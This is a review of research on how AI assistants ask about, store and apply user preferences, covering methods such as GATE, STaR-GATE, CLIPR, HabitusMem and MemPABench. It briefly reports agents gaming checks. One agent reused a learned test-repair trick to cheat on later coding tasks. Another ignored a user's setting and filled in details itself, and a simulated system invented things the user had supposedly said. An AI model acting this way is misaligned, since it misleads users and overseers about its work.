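A user asked for a hotel budget may think mostly about money and say "$200", but choose a $250 room when they see that it is next to the office. Neither answer is obviously the true one. Simon (2008) notes that researchers have compared forming a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people construct the preference instead of uncovering it. How often this happens depends on what "construct" means. *Values and preferences* argues that if the word means only that a preference changes with context, then people construct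 all their preferences. An agent mainly needs to consider whether a different wording would have produced a different answer. It probably would not if the user has a firm habit, such as always taking the aisle seat.

### Five ways to ask about a hotel budget

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example has to find a hotel for three days of meetings in New York. It could start with an open question, such as "What matters to you in a hotel, and what do you usually spend?" The user might reply that they like to walk to their meetings and that a client is paying, neither of which the assistant had thought to ask about. Open questions often reveal such things, but the user has to work out what is relevant and type it. The replies can also be vague or easy to misread. "Nothing too expensive" rules out almost no hotels, and a user who doesn't mention noise may not care about it or may have stayed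 only in quiet hotels.

"Is $200 a night all right?" is quick to answer, but a yes shows only that the user's limit is $200 or more. If the limit could fall in any of eight price bands, the assistant needs three well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the right one. The answers also reveal nothing about matters the assistant didn't ask about, and the figure in the question can influence the reply. Someone who would have said $160 if asked for a limit may accept $200 because the assistant mentioned it.

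A choice between concrete options suits people who can recognise what they want but not describe it. Polanyi gives the example of the British police, who showed witnesses a file of 550 facial features so that a witness could build a likeness by picking the eyes and chin that looked most like the suspect's. The assistant might offer a $180 room half an hour from the meetings and a $250 room five minutes away. If the user takes the nearer room for its location, they are willing to pay at least $70 more to save 25 minutes each way, a preference few people could have stated as a rule.

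The user has to compare two offers, and the assistant has to guess the reason for the choice. A user who picks the nearer hotel may want its gym, or may distrust cheap rooms. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model lists separate reasons why different people might choose each option, worded generally enough to apply to other pairs. The assistant could use a list like this to design its next question, such as a choice between two equally close hotels, only one of which has a gym.

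The assistant can also invent a borderline case to test whether the user would make an exception to a rule: "If a conference pushed every hotel within walking distance above $350, should I pay that or book farther out?" The answer shows whether the user would give up the budget or the location when no hotel satisfies both. This wording takes more thought than the others because the user has to imagine the situation before judging it. People may also spend real money differently from how they say they would, and asking about a case that will never come up wastes their time.

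Finally, the assistant can ask about something the user has done. Suppose it reserves a $190 room and the user replaces it with one at $240. The user can quickly answer "Why did you change that?" while the reason is fresh, although they have already had to redo the assistant's work. If they reply that the new hotel is closer to the office, the assistant learns that $190 was not their limit and that they will sometimes pay $50 more to be closer. But users can be wrong about their reasons, as Polanyi's cyclist is about balance, and may give the first explanation that sounds sensible. The assistant should therefore trust the change more than the explanation. If the user later replaces a nearby hotel with a more expensive one next door to it, distance is not the only thing they care about.

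### GATE

Open questions were hard to automate until language models could generate them and interpret the replies. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In earlier methods, people labeled ready-made examples or wrote instructions without questions to guide them.

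In the experiments, 388 people each spent five minutes explaining which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like (which is more a belief about rules than a preference). GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, others yes-or-no questions, and a third group about invented cases, such as a made-up article or an unusual email address. Other participants wrote a paragraph on their own, and in the article task some labelled real articles. Everyone then judged a set of test cases. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's judgments after reading that person's earlier responses.

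Open questions worked better than written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the stolen bread. For email addresses, where the rules have many exceptions, only invented cases did significantly better than asking nothing. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. The main score rewarded both how much a method learned and how quickly. After the full five minutes, the questions were generally still ahead, but not always significantly, so part of their advantage came from learning preferences faster.

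Participants also reported that the questions raised points they had not thought of. The questions may have uncovered existing preferences or helped to create new ones. To check for new preferences, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared people who answered GPT-4's questions with people who wrote alone. The two groups accepted each test case at similar rates. This is reassuring, but a comparison of averages would miss individuals who shifted in opposite directions.

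Later work has tried to choose questions more systematically and make the results easier to inspect. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called OPEN, which picks questions with a statistical method for designing experiments and uses a language model to put them into words. OPEN learned people's taste in news articles better than the statistical method or the language model did alone, but it could only ask people to compare pairs described by a fixed set of features. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) criticises earlier systems for showing little of how they turn subjective descriptions into something measurable. A user who asks for a "nice" hotel, for example, may want to know whether the agent took that to mean four stars or good reviews.

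### STaR-GATE

GATE depends on a model that asks good questions when instructed to. Andukuri and colleagues instead trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask better ones, using only simulated users. The training has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes biographies for 110 simulated users. It then sees each biography together with an everyday request, such as a request for a book recommendation, and writes an ideal reply for that user.
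2. The small model sees the request but not the biography. It holds ten short conversations with another model that plays the user, asking at most three questions in each.
3. The program keeps whichever of the ten conversations makes the ideal reply most likely.
4. The researchers retrain the small model on the questions in those conversations and on the replies it wrote after them. They then repeat the process with different users and requests.

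The third step keeps the conversation that makes the ideal reply most likely under the model as it was before training. This is the conversation *s* with the highest log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*), where *t* is the request, *g* is the ideal reply and *p* is the probability under that model. For example, if the ideal reply recommends a hotel beside the office, learning that the user walks to meetings makes it more likely, but learning their favourite colour does not. The program can therefore rank conversations without a person judging the questions.

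After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's replies over the original model's on 72% of tasks, where 50% would mean no difference. When two other models simulated the user, the win rate peaked at 65% and 62%.

Better questions explain only part of this gain. When the original model wrote the final replies using the trained model's conversations, the win rate reached 57% and then fell to 50%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning to use the answers. When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to reply and kept asking. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies, it made up facts about users, because those replies drew on biographies the model had never seen.

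The ideal replies are questionable too. One reply, to an astrophysicist who wants to prepare for a job interview, mentions her sailing and some mysterious letters she has been receiving. A model that learns to make such replies will probably learn to ask about hobbies, which a real astrophysicist might find irrelevant. The score also includes no penalty for the user's effort.

### PrefDisco

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform when simply instructed to find out a user's preferences. Twenty-one models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were given problems from ten existing tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Simulated users had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. These users answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The models had up to five turns, and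 a language model scored how well the final reply suited the user.

The researchers compared these replies with generic ones, for which the model saw only the problem. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29.0%), trying to personalise the replies made them suit users worse on average. The models are now more than a year old.

The models probably asked too few questions. They asked about 1.5 on average, although a user might care about any of 20 to 25 features of an explanation, and replies tended to fit better when models asked more. Li, Bose and colleagues also suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of the reply that had been fine. For instance, a user who asks for simpler language may get an explanation that leaves out the useful detail.

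When the researchers set the number of questions themselves, asking more made replies fit users' preferences better on social reasoning but worse on mathematics and science. Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems with generic replies, 61.8% when they had the user's full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Most of the loss appeared even when the models had the full list, so following the preferences seems to have interfered with solving the problem.

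*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the models also started from a poor guess. It used four of the same tests and scored replies from 0, for a generic reply, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. A small model told to ask informative questions scored 18–31, depending on the test, while a system that asked nothing and assumed other users' average preferences scored 72–82.

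The paper's method, CAPE, scored 77–87 after five questions. It learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a user dislikes a conversational tone, for example, CAPE raises its estimate that they want formal definitions and may ask about those next. A rival system that learned by trial and error often ignored the answers, and on the mathematics problems it asked every user the same questions. CAPE scored only 4 to 6 points higher than assuming average preferences did, so most of the benefit came from knowing what people tend to want. CAPE chooses what to ask about from a fixed list of features, so it does not address how to word a question about something not on the list.

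### ADAPT and Reflection-DPO

In a chat, an agent can ask its questions and then reply. In a longer task, it also has to notice when it reaches a decision the user would care about. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated cooking tasks on which REVOIR later did well. It includes eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each, of which five or six apply to any one task. The agent works in a text description of a home with around 160 movable objects. It has to search the cupboards, cook and serve, and it can ask the user a question at any step.

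Patel and colleagues also introduced Reflection-DPO, a training method that identifies when to ask a question by comparing two models, a student and a teacher. Only the teacher has access to the user's preferences. As the student works through a task, the teacher generates the action it would take in the student's place at each step. If the two models' actions differ, the student may be missing information.

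Suppose the student is about to serve plain cereal and the teacher would add almonds. The student sees the teacher's choice and writes a question that might have led it there, such as one about toppings. The method then calculates how much the question helps:

Δ = *P*(teacher's action | history, question) − *P*(teacher's action | history),

where both probabilities are the student's. If Δ is above a threshold, the student learns to ask the question at that point. If it is too low, the student learns the teacher's action instead, unless that action was so unlikely for the student that some information must still be missing. In that case the method discards the example. When the student already considers the teacher's action more likely than its own, it learns the action without a question. The last stage, direct preference optimization (the DPO in the name), makes the selected question or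 action more likely and the student's original action less likely.

This training produced the fine-tuned agent in the earlier table of REVOIR's results, which satisfied 43% of new users' preferences. The untrained model satisfied 34.3% and asked 2.3 questions per task, about a quarter as many as the fine-tuned agent. A version of STaR-GATE adapted to these tasks satisfied 33.5%. It learned from the student's own most successful attempts, which probably contained too few questions to teach the student to ask.

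When the researchers left out the step that generates questions and trained the student to copy the teacher directly, the student satisfied 16.5% of preferences, little more than half as many as an agent that never asked. The teacher already knows the preferences and has no need to ask, so the student learned to act as if it knew them too. STaR-GATE's model did the same when it was trained on ideal replies.

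The trained agent also varied its wording. It asked whether the user wanted any toppings on their cereal, listed milk, sugar and syrup as examples when it asked about coffee, and used a plain yes-or-no question when there were few options. An agent that had to ask before every action wasted some questions on things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how much the wording contributed to the results. The training also did not penalise questions, and the agent asked four or five more per task than there were preferences to find.

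### Preferences that show only in behaviour, and careless answers

The simulated users in STaR-GATE, PrefDisco and ADAPT have no tacit preferences, because their profiles put every preference into words before the agent asks about it. None of them could, for example, say that price matters most but always book the hotel nearest the office. GATE came closer to testing tacit preferences, because real people judged test cases after answering questions, and their judgments could contradict their answers. But they only judged examples on a screen, and did not have to spend money or live with the result.

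An agent that serves one person for months could also learn from what that person does. Patel and colleagues chose questions partly because showing an agent how to do every household task would be too much work for the user. But hotel bookings take no extra work, since the user makes them anyway. An assistant could compare them with the user's stated budget and ask about the difference: "You told me $200, but your last three hotels cost about $250. Should I look up to $250?" None of these four methods combines questions with a record of behaviour in this way.

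They also assume that users answer with care. GATE paid its participants and told them to answer accurately and comprehensively. PrefDisco's simulated users say little but answer truthfully. A real user in a hurry may approve $200 without reading the question, or give a different figure next week. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not test noisy or inconsistent answers. They also found that a simulated user can be too agreeable. When they made theirs more talkative, the rival system that learned by trial and error began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

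## Storing an answer and applying it to later tasks

Even a user who answers a question carefully may have to answer it again later if the agent loses the answer or doesn't use it. Suppose that on 3 March the agent is arranging a phone call with a supplier and asks the user which times to avoid. The user replies, "No calls before ten." Three weeks later, a client proposes a call at 9:30 on Thursday, and the user leaves the agent to settle the time. The agent should suggest a later slot without asking again. To do that, it has to extract the answer from the conversation, write it as a note, attach the context and date, store it, retrieve it when the client writes, and apply it.

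### From the answer to the decision

The assistant fails to extract a preference if it treats the reply as a detail of the supplier's call. It schedules the call for eleven but saves nothing about mornings to memory before the session ends. This is more likely when the user only grumbles about an early call and never states a rule.

An agent can change what the user meant by rewording an answer when storing it. "No phone calls before 10:00" is close to the original, but "Dislikes early meetings" also covers meetings in person and leaves open whether 9:45 is early. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) include a conversation in which a user wants no caffeine after 2 pm. Their system turns this into a rule against caffeine "after lunch", which would rule out coffee at 1 pm for someone who eats at noon.

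The note should record that the user was answering a question about a work call. Otherwise, the assistant cannot tell whether the rule also covers the user's sister, who likes to call at nine on Saturdays. The note also needs a date so the assistant can tell whether it is newer than another note that contradicts it. If the assistant keeps both notes, the contradiction remains, but if it overwrites the old one, it loses the evidence that the user's preference changed.

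Retrieval fails if the client's message brings up the wrong memories. A search for text similar to "Can we talk at 9:30 on Thursday?" may return the last three conversations with that client and miss the note about mornings.

A model may not apply the note even when it receives it. *Leto* (2026) measures retrieval and application separately on PrefEval, which tests whether an agent follows a preference from earlier in a conversation. When the model received the full history, it always had the preference available but followed it in only 3.3% of cases. The paper's own memory system, which supplies preferences in a short standing profile, delivered the right preference in 84% of cases, and the agent followed 64% of the preferences it received. Other memory systems delivered 12–69%, and agents followed 32–56% of those. The measure of delivery is crude, since it counts a preference as present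 when 40% of its main words appear. But the difference from the full-history result is large enough to suggest that a model uses a short note much more readily than the same information in a long record.

### Memory designs

Memory systems differ in which of these steps they perform when the user answers and which they leave until the next task.

| Design | What it keeps after "No calls before ten" | What the model reads when the client proposes 9:30 |
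|---|---|---|
| One text file | A line in a file about the user | The whole file |
| Search over raw messages | The user's message, word for word | The past messages most similar to the new one |
| Extracted notes | A short note, such as "User takes no calls before 10:00" | The notes most similar to the new message |
| Structured fields | An entry, such as "earliest call: 10:00" | The fields for this kind of task |
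| Beliefs | A claim with its evidence, or with a probability | The claims that bear on the decision |

If the answers are stored in one text file, the model reads the whole file, so retrieval cannot fail. The user can also open the file and correct a line. But the file grows, so a language model has to condense it occasionally, and each time it may drop a word, such as "work", that limited where a rule applied. Mehri and colleagues used written notes of this general kind, and their agents needed shorter conversations in later sessions.

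An agent that searches raw messages keeps the user's wording and doesn't have to decide in advance what matters. But the search returns messages that resemble the current request, and these may not be the ones the agent should follow. Extracted notes are shorter and easier to search, but they can lose the evidence for what they say about the user. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference the user has confirmed many times and one a system guessed from a single remark often enter memory in the same form.

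Structured fields can keep different kinds of information about a user apart. *VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system on China's 114 telephone hotline that routes callers to agents for travel, health care and other services. Its memory has separate places for preferences that callers state as generally true, habits that the system infers from repeated choices, and temporary details such as a current booking. After a call, the system saves a compact summary instead of the transcript. It looks up preferences by field and searches recent details by meaning. Although the hotline is a real deployment, the researchers had too little data to evaluate the memory, so the design is sensible but untested. Fields also work only for preferences that the designers expected. For example, a field for the earliest call time can't store an exception such as "unless it's my daughter's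 school".

A system that stores beliefs can record how sure it is of them. The methods of Bose et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. use probabilities to choose the next question. An agent could also apply Bayes' rule to these probabilities to work out which later tasks an old answer covers.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that "no calls before ten" means all calls or only work calls. Then the user happily takes a call from their sister at nine on a Saturday. If the rule covered all calls, the assistant would expect this with a probability of only 0.1, and if it covered only work calls, with a probability of 0.8. The probability that the rule covers all calls drops from 0.5 to

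(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

One observation is almost enough to decide between the two readings. But the assistant had to supply the values 0.1 and 0.8 itself, and it could only compare the two readings it had thought of. If the user's real rule is "no calls before ten on days when I'm writing", the assistant can't discover it through this calculation.

### HabitusMem

HabitusMem also calls its records beliefs but puts no numbers on them. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations it applies to), and its status. The status shows whether the claim is active, a later preference has replaced it, or the user has asked the agent to stop using it. The record for the example might be "no phone calls before 10:00 | evidence: user's answer, 3 March | scope: work calls | status: active". A one-off instruction, such as oat milk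 in today's order, gets the scope "this delivery only", so the agent can follow it today without adding oat milk to every later order.

Lu and colleagues derive these parts from a formula for how a belief should change over time:

*b*ₜ(θ) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | θ) Σ *p*(θ | θ′) *b*ₜ₋₁(θ′).

Here θ is what the user wants now, θ′ is what they wanted before, and *o*ₜ is the latest thing they said or did. The sum allows for a change in the preference since the last observation, which the calculation about the sister's call left out. The formula is only a guide to what a record should contain, because Lu and colleagues consider the exact calculation impractical for conversations in ordinary language. The system instead cites the evidence and leaves the agent to judge its strength.

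A small language model, called the writer, produces the records. It reads the current request and as much of the raw history as fits, then writes down only the claims relevant to that request. The system keeps the raw history, and the writer starts again from it whenever the request or history changes. A badly worded record therefore never becomes the source for the next one, as can happen when a model repeatedly condenses the same file. However, the writer has to reread thousands of words for every new request.

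Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 questions whose right answers depend on a persona's past conversations. With HabitusMem, the larger of two agents answered 53.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.9% with the best rival compact memory and 44.6% with no memory. Giving the agent the full history raised this to 56.9% but took about 62 times as much text. When the agent had to write its own answers, however, it scored 0.326 with HabitusMem, 0.256 with no memory and 0.227 with the full history. Lu and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice options reminded the agent of the preference. Users don't supply such options when they ask for help, so the written answers are probably the better guide to everyday use.

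They also used VitaBench 2.0, in which an agent orders deliveries, books travel and handles in-store services for simulated users. The same agent attempted each of 771 tasks four times. With an ordinary summary of the history, it succeeded at least once on 61% of tasks but all four times on only 7%. With HabitusMem, the figures were 56% and 13%. For someone who gives an agent the same errand every week, succeeding every time matters more than succeeding once. Still, 13% is low, and giving the agent the user's true preferences did not raise it, so knowing what the user wants was only part of the difficulty.

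The labels for evidence, scope and status made only a small difference on multiple-choice questions. A version trained on the same examples without the labels got 52.4% right, 1.3 percentage points less than the version with them, though the gap was larger on written answers. Hiding the current request from the trained writer lowered accuracy to 40%. Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting the claims that matter for the decision.

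The labels did help in some of a small set of invented cases. In ten of these, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, then asked for something for themselves alone. HabitusMem recorded this limit every time. One agent respected it in all ten cases, compared with seven when it had plain notes, but another agent with equally clear records respected it in only two. Both agents did badly in the ten cases where the user had asked them to forget a preference. The records marked the preference as withdrawn every time, but one agent answered correctly in one case and the other in two.

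### CLIPR

An answer about one case becomes more useful if the agent can turn it into a rule for others. CLIPR, the system of Hyk and Saisubramanian, does this with a written list of rules. It works as follows:

1. The designers give a language model about ten example requests, each with several acceptable actions. One might be "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", with iced green tea, water and coffee to choose from. The examples do not show which action the user would prefer.
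2. The model looks for a respect in which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, that the conversation has not yet settled. It asks the user about that.
3. It repeats this until it judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions, and then writes the numbered rules.
4. For each new task, a model reads the rules and picks one of the available actions.
5. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the system may ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged.

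The examples help the agent find out which situations an answer applies to. For the phone rule, they could include a video meeting at nine, a relative ringing on a Saturday, and a client in Tokyo who is free only at eight. It is unclear whether "No calls before ten" applies to these cases, so the agent could usefully ask about each one.

The method has demanding assumptions. Preferences must stay the same, and the user must accept or reject every decision so that the system can track its accuracy. In the experiments, answer keys supplied this feedback. Hyk and Saisubramanian adapted three existing datasets, wrote one consistent set of preferences for each, and had a language model play the user. They compared CLIPR with GATE, which keeps the whole question-and-answer conversation and rereads it for every choice, and with CIPHER, which infers preferences from the difference between what the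 agent did and what the user wanted. These are the shares of choices that matched the simulated user's preferences, averaged over four models:

| Method | Kitchen requests (AmbiK) | Tidying a house (Housekeep) | Fetching objects (Mobile Manipulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference information | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER, better version | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
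| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

CLIPR also made far fewer language model calls than CIPHER, by up to 96%. Models could often use rules that a different model had written, although some combinations worked much better than others. Stored rules can therefore remain useful when a user's assistant switches to a new model. The comparison with GATE suggests that turning a conversation into rules helps, but it does not isolate that step, since CLIPR could also ask follow-up questions after mistakes.

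Hyk and Saisubramanian then ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five opening questions, and the researchers tested what the systems had learned on 55 choices. Fourteen of these resembled the examples. The other 41 were unfamiliar because they introduced new objects, diets or social situations, or were set outside the kitchen but depended on the same underlying preference. All three methods worked from one fixed set of preferences, so the study tested how well they captured known preferences, not how they would handle a person who changes their mind.

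On the familiar choices, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On the unfamiliar ones, CLIPR was right 87.3% of the time, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead was statistically significant only against CIPHER. Surprisingly, every method did better on the unfamiliar choices, apparently because common sense was enough for most of them. In a separate run with simulated users, models with no information about the user got 78.7% of the unfamiliar choices right, compared with 55.4% of the familiar ones. CLIPR's 87.3% is therefore only weak evidence that its rules carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the other methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

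People may approve a list of rules without noticing how broadly each one applies. In the printed conversation, CLIPR asks whether the user likes drinks cold or hot with a meal. The user says "Cold, always", and the rule becomes "Always serve drinks cold." This is no longer limited to meals, so a user who wants hot tea at bedtime will get it cold. The instructions to the model encourage such broad rules. They require clear directives, include "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example, and contain nothing about exceptions.

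### MemPABench

MemPABench, Li and colleagues' test of preferences about help, shows what happens to such rules over months of use. They took four characters from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, inferred from the scripts how each would want an assistant to behave, and changed the names so that models could not recognise them. A language model then played each character through 99 sessions covering four months of work and personal life.

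Each simulated user has 14 interaction preferences, each with one setting for work and one for personal life, so the agent has 28 settings to learn. One preference, for example, is whether the agent should fill in missing information itself, ask about everything at once, or ask one question at a time. The work and personal settings differ in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference. In five of the 99 sessions, an event leads the user to change a setting.

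The users reveal a preference only by reacting to what the agent has just done, so the agent has to do more than store a plain answer like "no calls before ten". After the last session, the agent goes through 28 short test sessions, one for each setting. In each, it has to name the setting it will use, and software around the model then helps carry it out, for example by holding back an email until the user approves it.

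Li and colleagues ran four models with four kinds of memory: a text file that the agent reads in full, a search over raw messages, and two products, Mem0 and MemOS, that extract notes and search them. For comparison, they tested each model with no memory and with the right setting in its instructions.

| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts, where they differ | One context's setting used in both |
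|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 7.4% |
| Text file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| Right setting in the instructions | 99.0% | 99.5% | – |

Choosing at random would be right 45.2% of the time, so four months of experience barely helped agents that relied on search. The file added 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). General capability didn't help. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the models by an outside index, had the lowest average across the memory systems. Agents had more trouble with preferences about what they do, such as whether to act before asking, than with preferences about how their replies read. With no memory, they chose the right settings for their actions only 40.3% of the time, worse than chance, and the file raised this to 54.3%.

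To find out why search failed, Li and colleagues had two language models check the information the agents had just before they chose. It included an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases with the three search systems and in 60 of 111 with the file.

In one case, an agent had sent a user an unprompted reminder at work, and the user had objected. All four memory systems had stored the objection. When the agent later had to decide whether to contact this user unprompted, the search over raw messages returned the reminder without the objection, and the two products returned other events. The agents using these three systems all contacted the user again. Only the agent with the file saw the objection, and it did not contact the user. The researchers examined just two decisions in this detail, but the counts show the same pattern. A complaint about a reminder has little in common with the next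 task, so a search for similar text is unlikely to find it.

The file also caused a serious problem when a user wanted different things at work and at home. Agents with the file got both right for only 14.4% of these pairs of preferences, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. That difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 17.1 points worse to 1.4 points better. There is much stronger evidence for the cause, which is that agents with the file more often used one context's setting in both. They did so for 26.9% of the pairs, compared with 6.0% for agents with no memory, and the rate was higher with the file for every model and every user.

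For example, one user asks the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The model that maintains the file records this as a general rule, without noting that the request was made in a personal session, and the rule stays in the file for months. When the user later objects to it at work, the model records the objection as a narrow exception for closely related items. In the work test, where the user wants all topics handled together, three of the four models chose to handle them one at a time on every attempt.

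Agents also failed to follow some settings even when the right one was in their instructions. They chose the right setting almost every time. According to a language-model judge, their behaviour then matched it in 95% of cases for 25 of the 30 settings, but in only 60% for the other five. Three of these five require the agent to say less, by hiding its reasoning, being brief, or recommending a single option. The other two require it to request missing details, either all at once or one at a time. With these five settings, the models kept explaining too much or asking too little.

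Storing a user's wish for more questions does not guarantee that the agent will ask them. In one test, an agent had to ask for each missing detail before adding an errand to the calendar. It selected the setting that required this, but declared that nothing was missing and then told the user about two details it had filled in itself.

The simulated users were characters from situation comedies, and the model that simulated them also scored the agents, although a second model's scores broadly agreed. The percentages may well differ for real people. The findings about search and scope failures are easier to trust, because those failures come from how the systems store and find text.

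### Keeping a rule where it belongs

Other work has also found that agents apply stored preferences too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents write their own memories during harmless sessions and later use them where they don't fit. For instance, an agent learned a way of repairing tests on earlier coding tasks that led it to cheat on later ones. Filters for malicious content cannot catch this, because the memories contain none. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that apply one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. The assistant would make this mistake if it refused a 9:30 slot for a team call that its user didn't plan to join. To test for such errors, *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so an agent cannot do well by always applying the preference or always ignoring it.

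An agent can guard against much of this when it writes the note. For the example, the record could be:

- Rule: no phone calls before 10:00
- User's words: "No calls before ten."
- Source: the user's answer when the assistant asked which times to avoid for a supplier's call, 3 March
- Scope: work calls; family and weekends unknown
- Basis: the user stated it

Storing the user's own words with the rule takes little space and lets the agent check them when it is unclear whether the rule covers a new case. If CLIPR's robot could see the user's "2 pm" beside the rule "after lunch", it would know what to do at one o'clock.

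The basis for a rule matters because the assistant might have inferred the same rule after the user declined three early calls, which may have clashed with a school run that ends in June. An inferred rule deserves less trust than a stated one, so the assistant has more reason to check it before turning a client down.

The assistant also uses the record to note what it does not know. When the user's sister proposes nine on Saturday, the assistant can see that the rule's scope is unsettled and ask, "Does the ten o'clock rule apply to family too?" If the assistant had written "always" in March, it would have had no reason to ask.

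Some models don't act on a preference even when it is clearly recorded, as with the agent that respected only two of ten recorded limits. Ordinary software can help enforce rules about actions, as it did in MemPABench when it held back emails. The assistant's calendar tool could hold any work call before ten o'clock until the user approves it, whatever the model decides. The rule's scope then has to be right, because the tool would enforce an overly broad rule just as reliably.

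## How few or biased answers teach an agent the wrong preference

An agent can store an answer accurately, follow it every time, and still give the user the wrong result because it misread the answer. Sometimes it has too little evidence, and sometimes it has plenty but misunderstands what led the user to choose, approve or say nothing.

### Few answers fit many preferences

Suppose the assistant sees that its user has booked three cheap hotels in New York. The user may be thrifty. They may be glad to take a better room but be held back by their employer's spending limit. Or they may like the neighbourhood, where every hotel is cheap. All three explanations lead to the same booking on the next work trip to New York, so the assistant can do well there without identifying the right one, but they lead to different bookings on a family holiday in Lisbon.

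More cheap bookings on work trips would not show whether the user is thrifty or is keeping to an employer's limit. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If both kinds of user choose a cheap hotel on 90% of work trips, thirty cheap bookings leave the odds unchanged. The assistant will still have become very sure that the user "prefers cheap hotels", which is true only of work trips if the employer's limit is the reason. One holiday booking would be more informative than all thirty. If a thrifty user books a cheap hotel on 90% of holidays and the other user on 30%, a single cheap holiday booking triples the odds that the user is thrifty.

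The assistant can look for such a case by varying the options, such as by offering a cheap hotel in another part of New York. It can also ask for the reason: "Is that your own budget or your company's?" Asking takes one question, while varying the options may take several trips, but people can be mistaken about their reasons.

Until the assistant knows which explanation is right, it should keep all of them in its notes, act where they agree and ask the user where they don't. Like the rule about early calls, this helps only if the assistant has thought of the right explanation.

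### Options the user never considered

To learn from a choice, an agent needs to know what else the user could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

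The robot in this work interprets a choice *c* with a common formula:

*P*(*c* | θ, *C*) = exp(β *r*(*c*; θ)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c*′; θ)).

Here *C* is the choice set, meaning the options the robot thinks the person was choosing from. The sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The term *r*(*c*; θ) is how good option *c* is for someone who wants θ, and β is how reliably people pick the better option.

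Suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to prefer upscale hotels or plain, cheap ones. A hotel of the preferred kind is worth 1, the other kind 0, and β is 2. The user books an upscale hotel. If the user compared it with a cheap one, the formula gives this choice a probability of 0.88 for someone who likes upscale hotels and 0.12 for someone who likes cheap ones, so the assistant's belief that the user likes upscale hotels should rise from 50% to 88%. But if the cheap hotel was on the second page of results and the user never saw it, both probabilities are 1, and the belief should stay at 50%.

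Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in small grid worlds, where a simulated person showed a robot a route past patches of lava. They calculated how much worse the robot then did than one that knew the person's real options. In the typical case it did no worse, because its mistaken belief led to the same route. The averages varied much more:

| The person's options and the robot's assumption | Average loss |
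|---|---|
| Both include the best route; the robot assumes too few others | 0.04 |
| Both include the best route; the robot assumes too many others | −0.04 |
| Both include the best route; each has some the other lacks | −0.001 |
| The person overlooks the best route; the robot assumes too many | 0.23 |
| The person overlooks the best route; each has some the other lacks | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because the mistakes they describe are opposites. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, any harm from mistaking a large set for a small one equals the benefit of the opposite mistake. In the last row, the route the person chose could be the worst of those the robot considered. When it was, the robot learned the opposite of the person's true preference, and its loss reached 24.7 in one case.

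They suggest that a robot should err towards overestimating how many options a person considered. This is sensible when people have considered several, but the peanut robot overestimated and learned the wrong preference from a shopper who had noticed only one. An assistant often supplies the options itself, so it has a better remedy. It can store the list with the user's choice, although it won't know how much of the list the user read.

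### When small errors stay small

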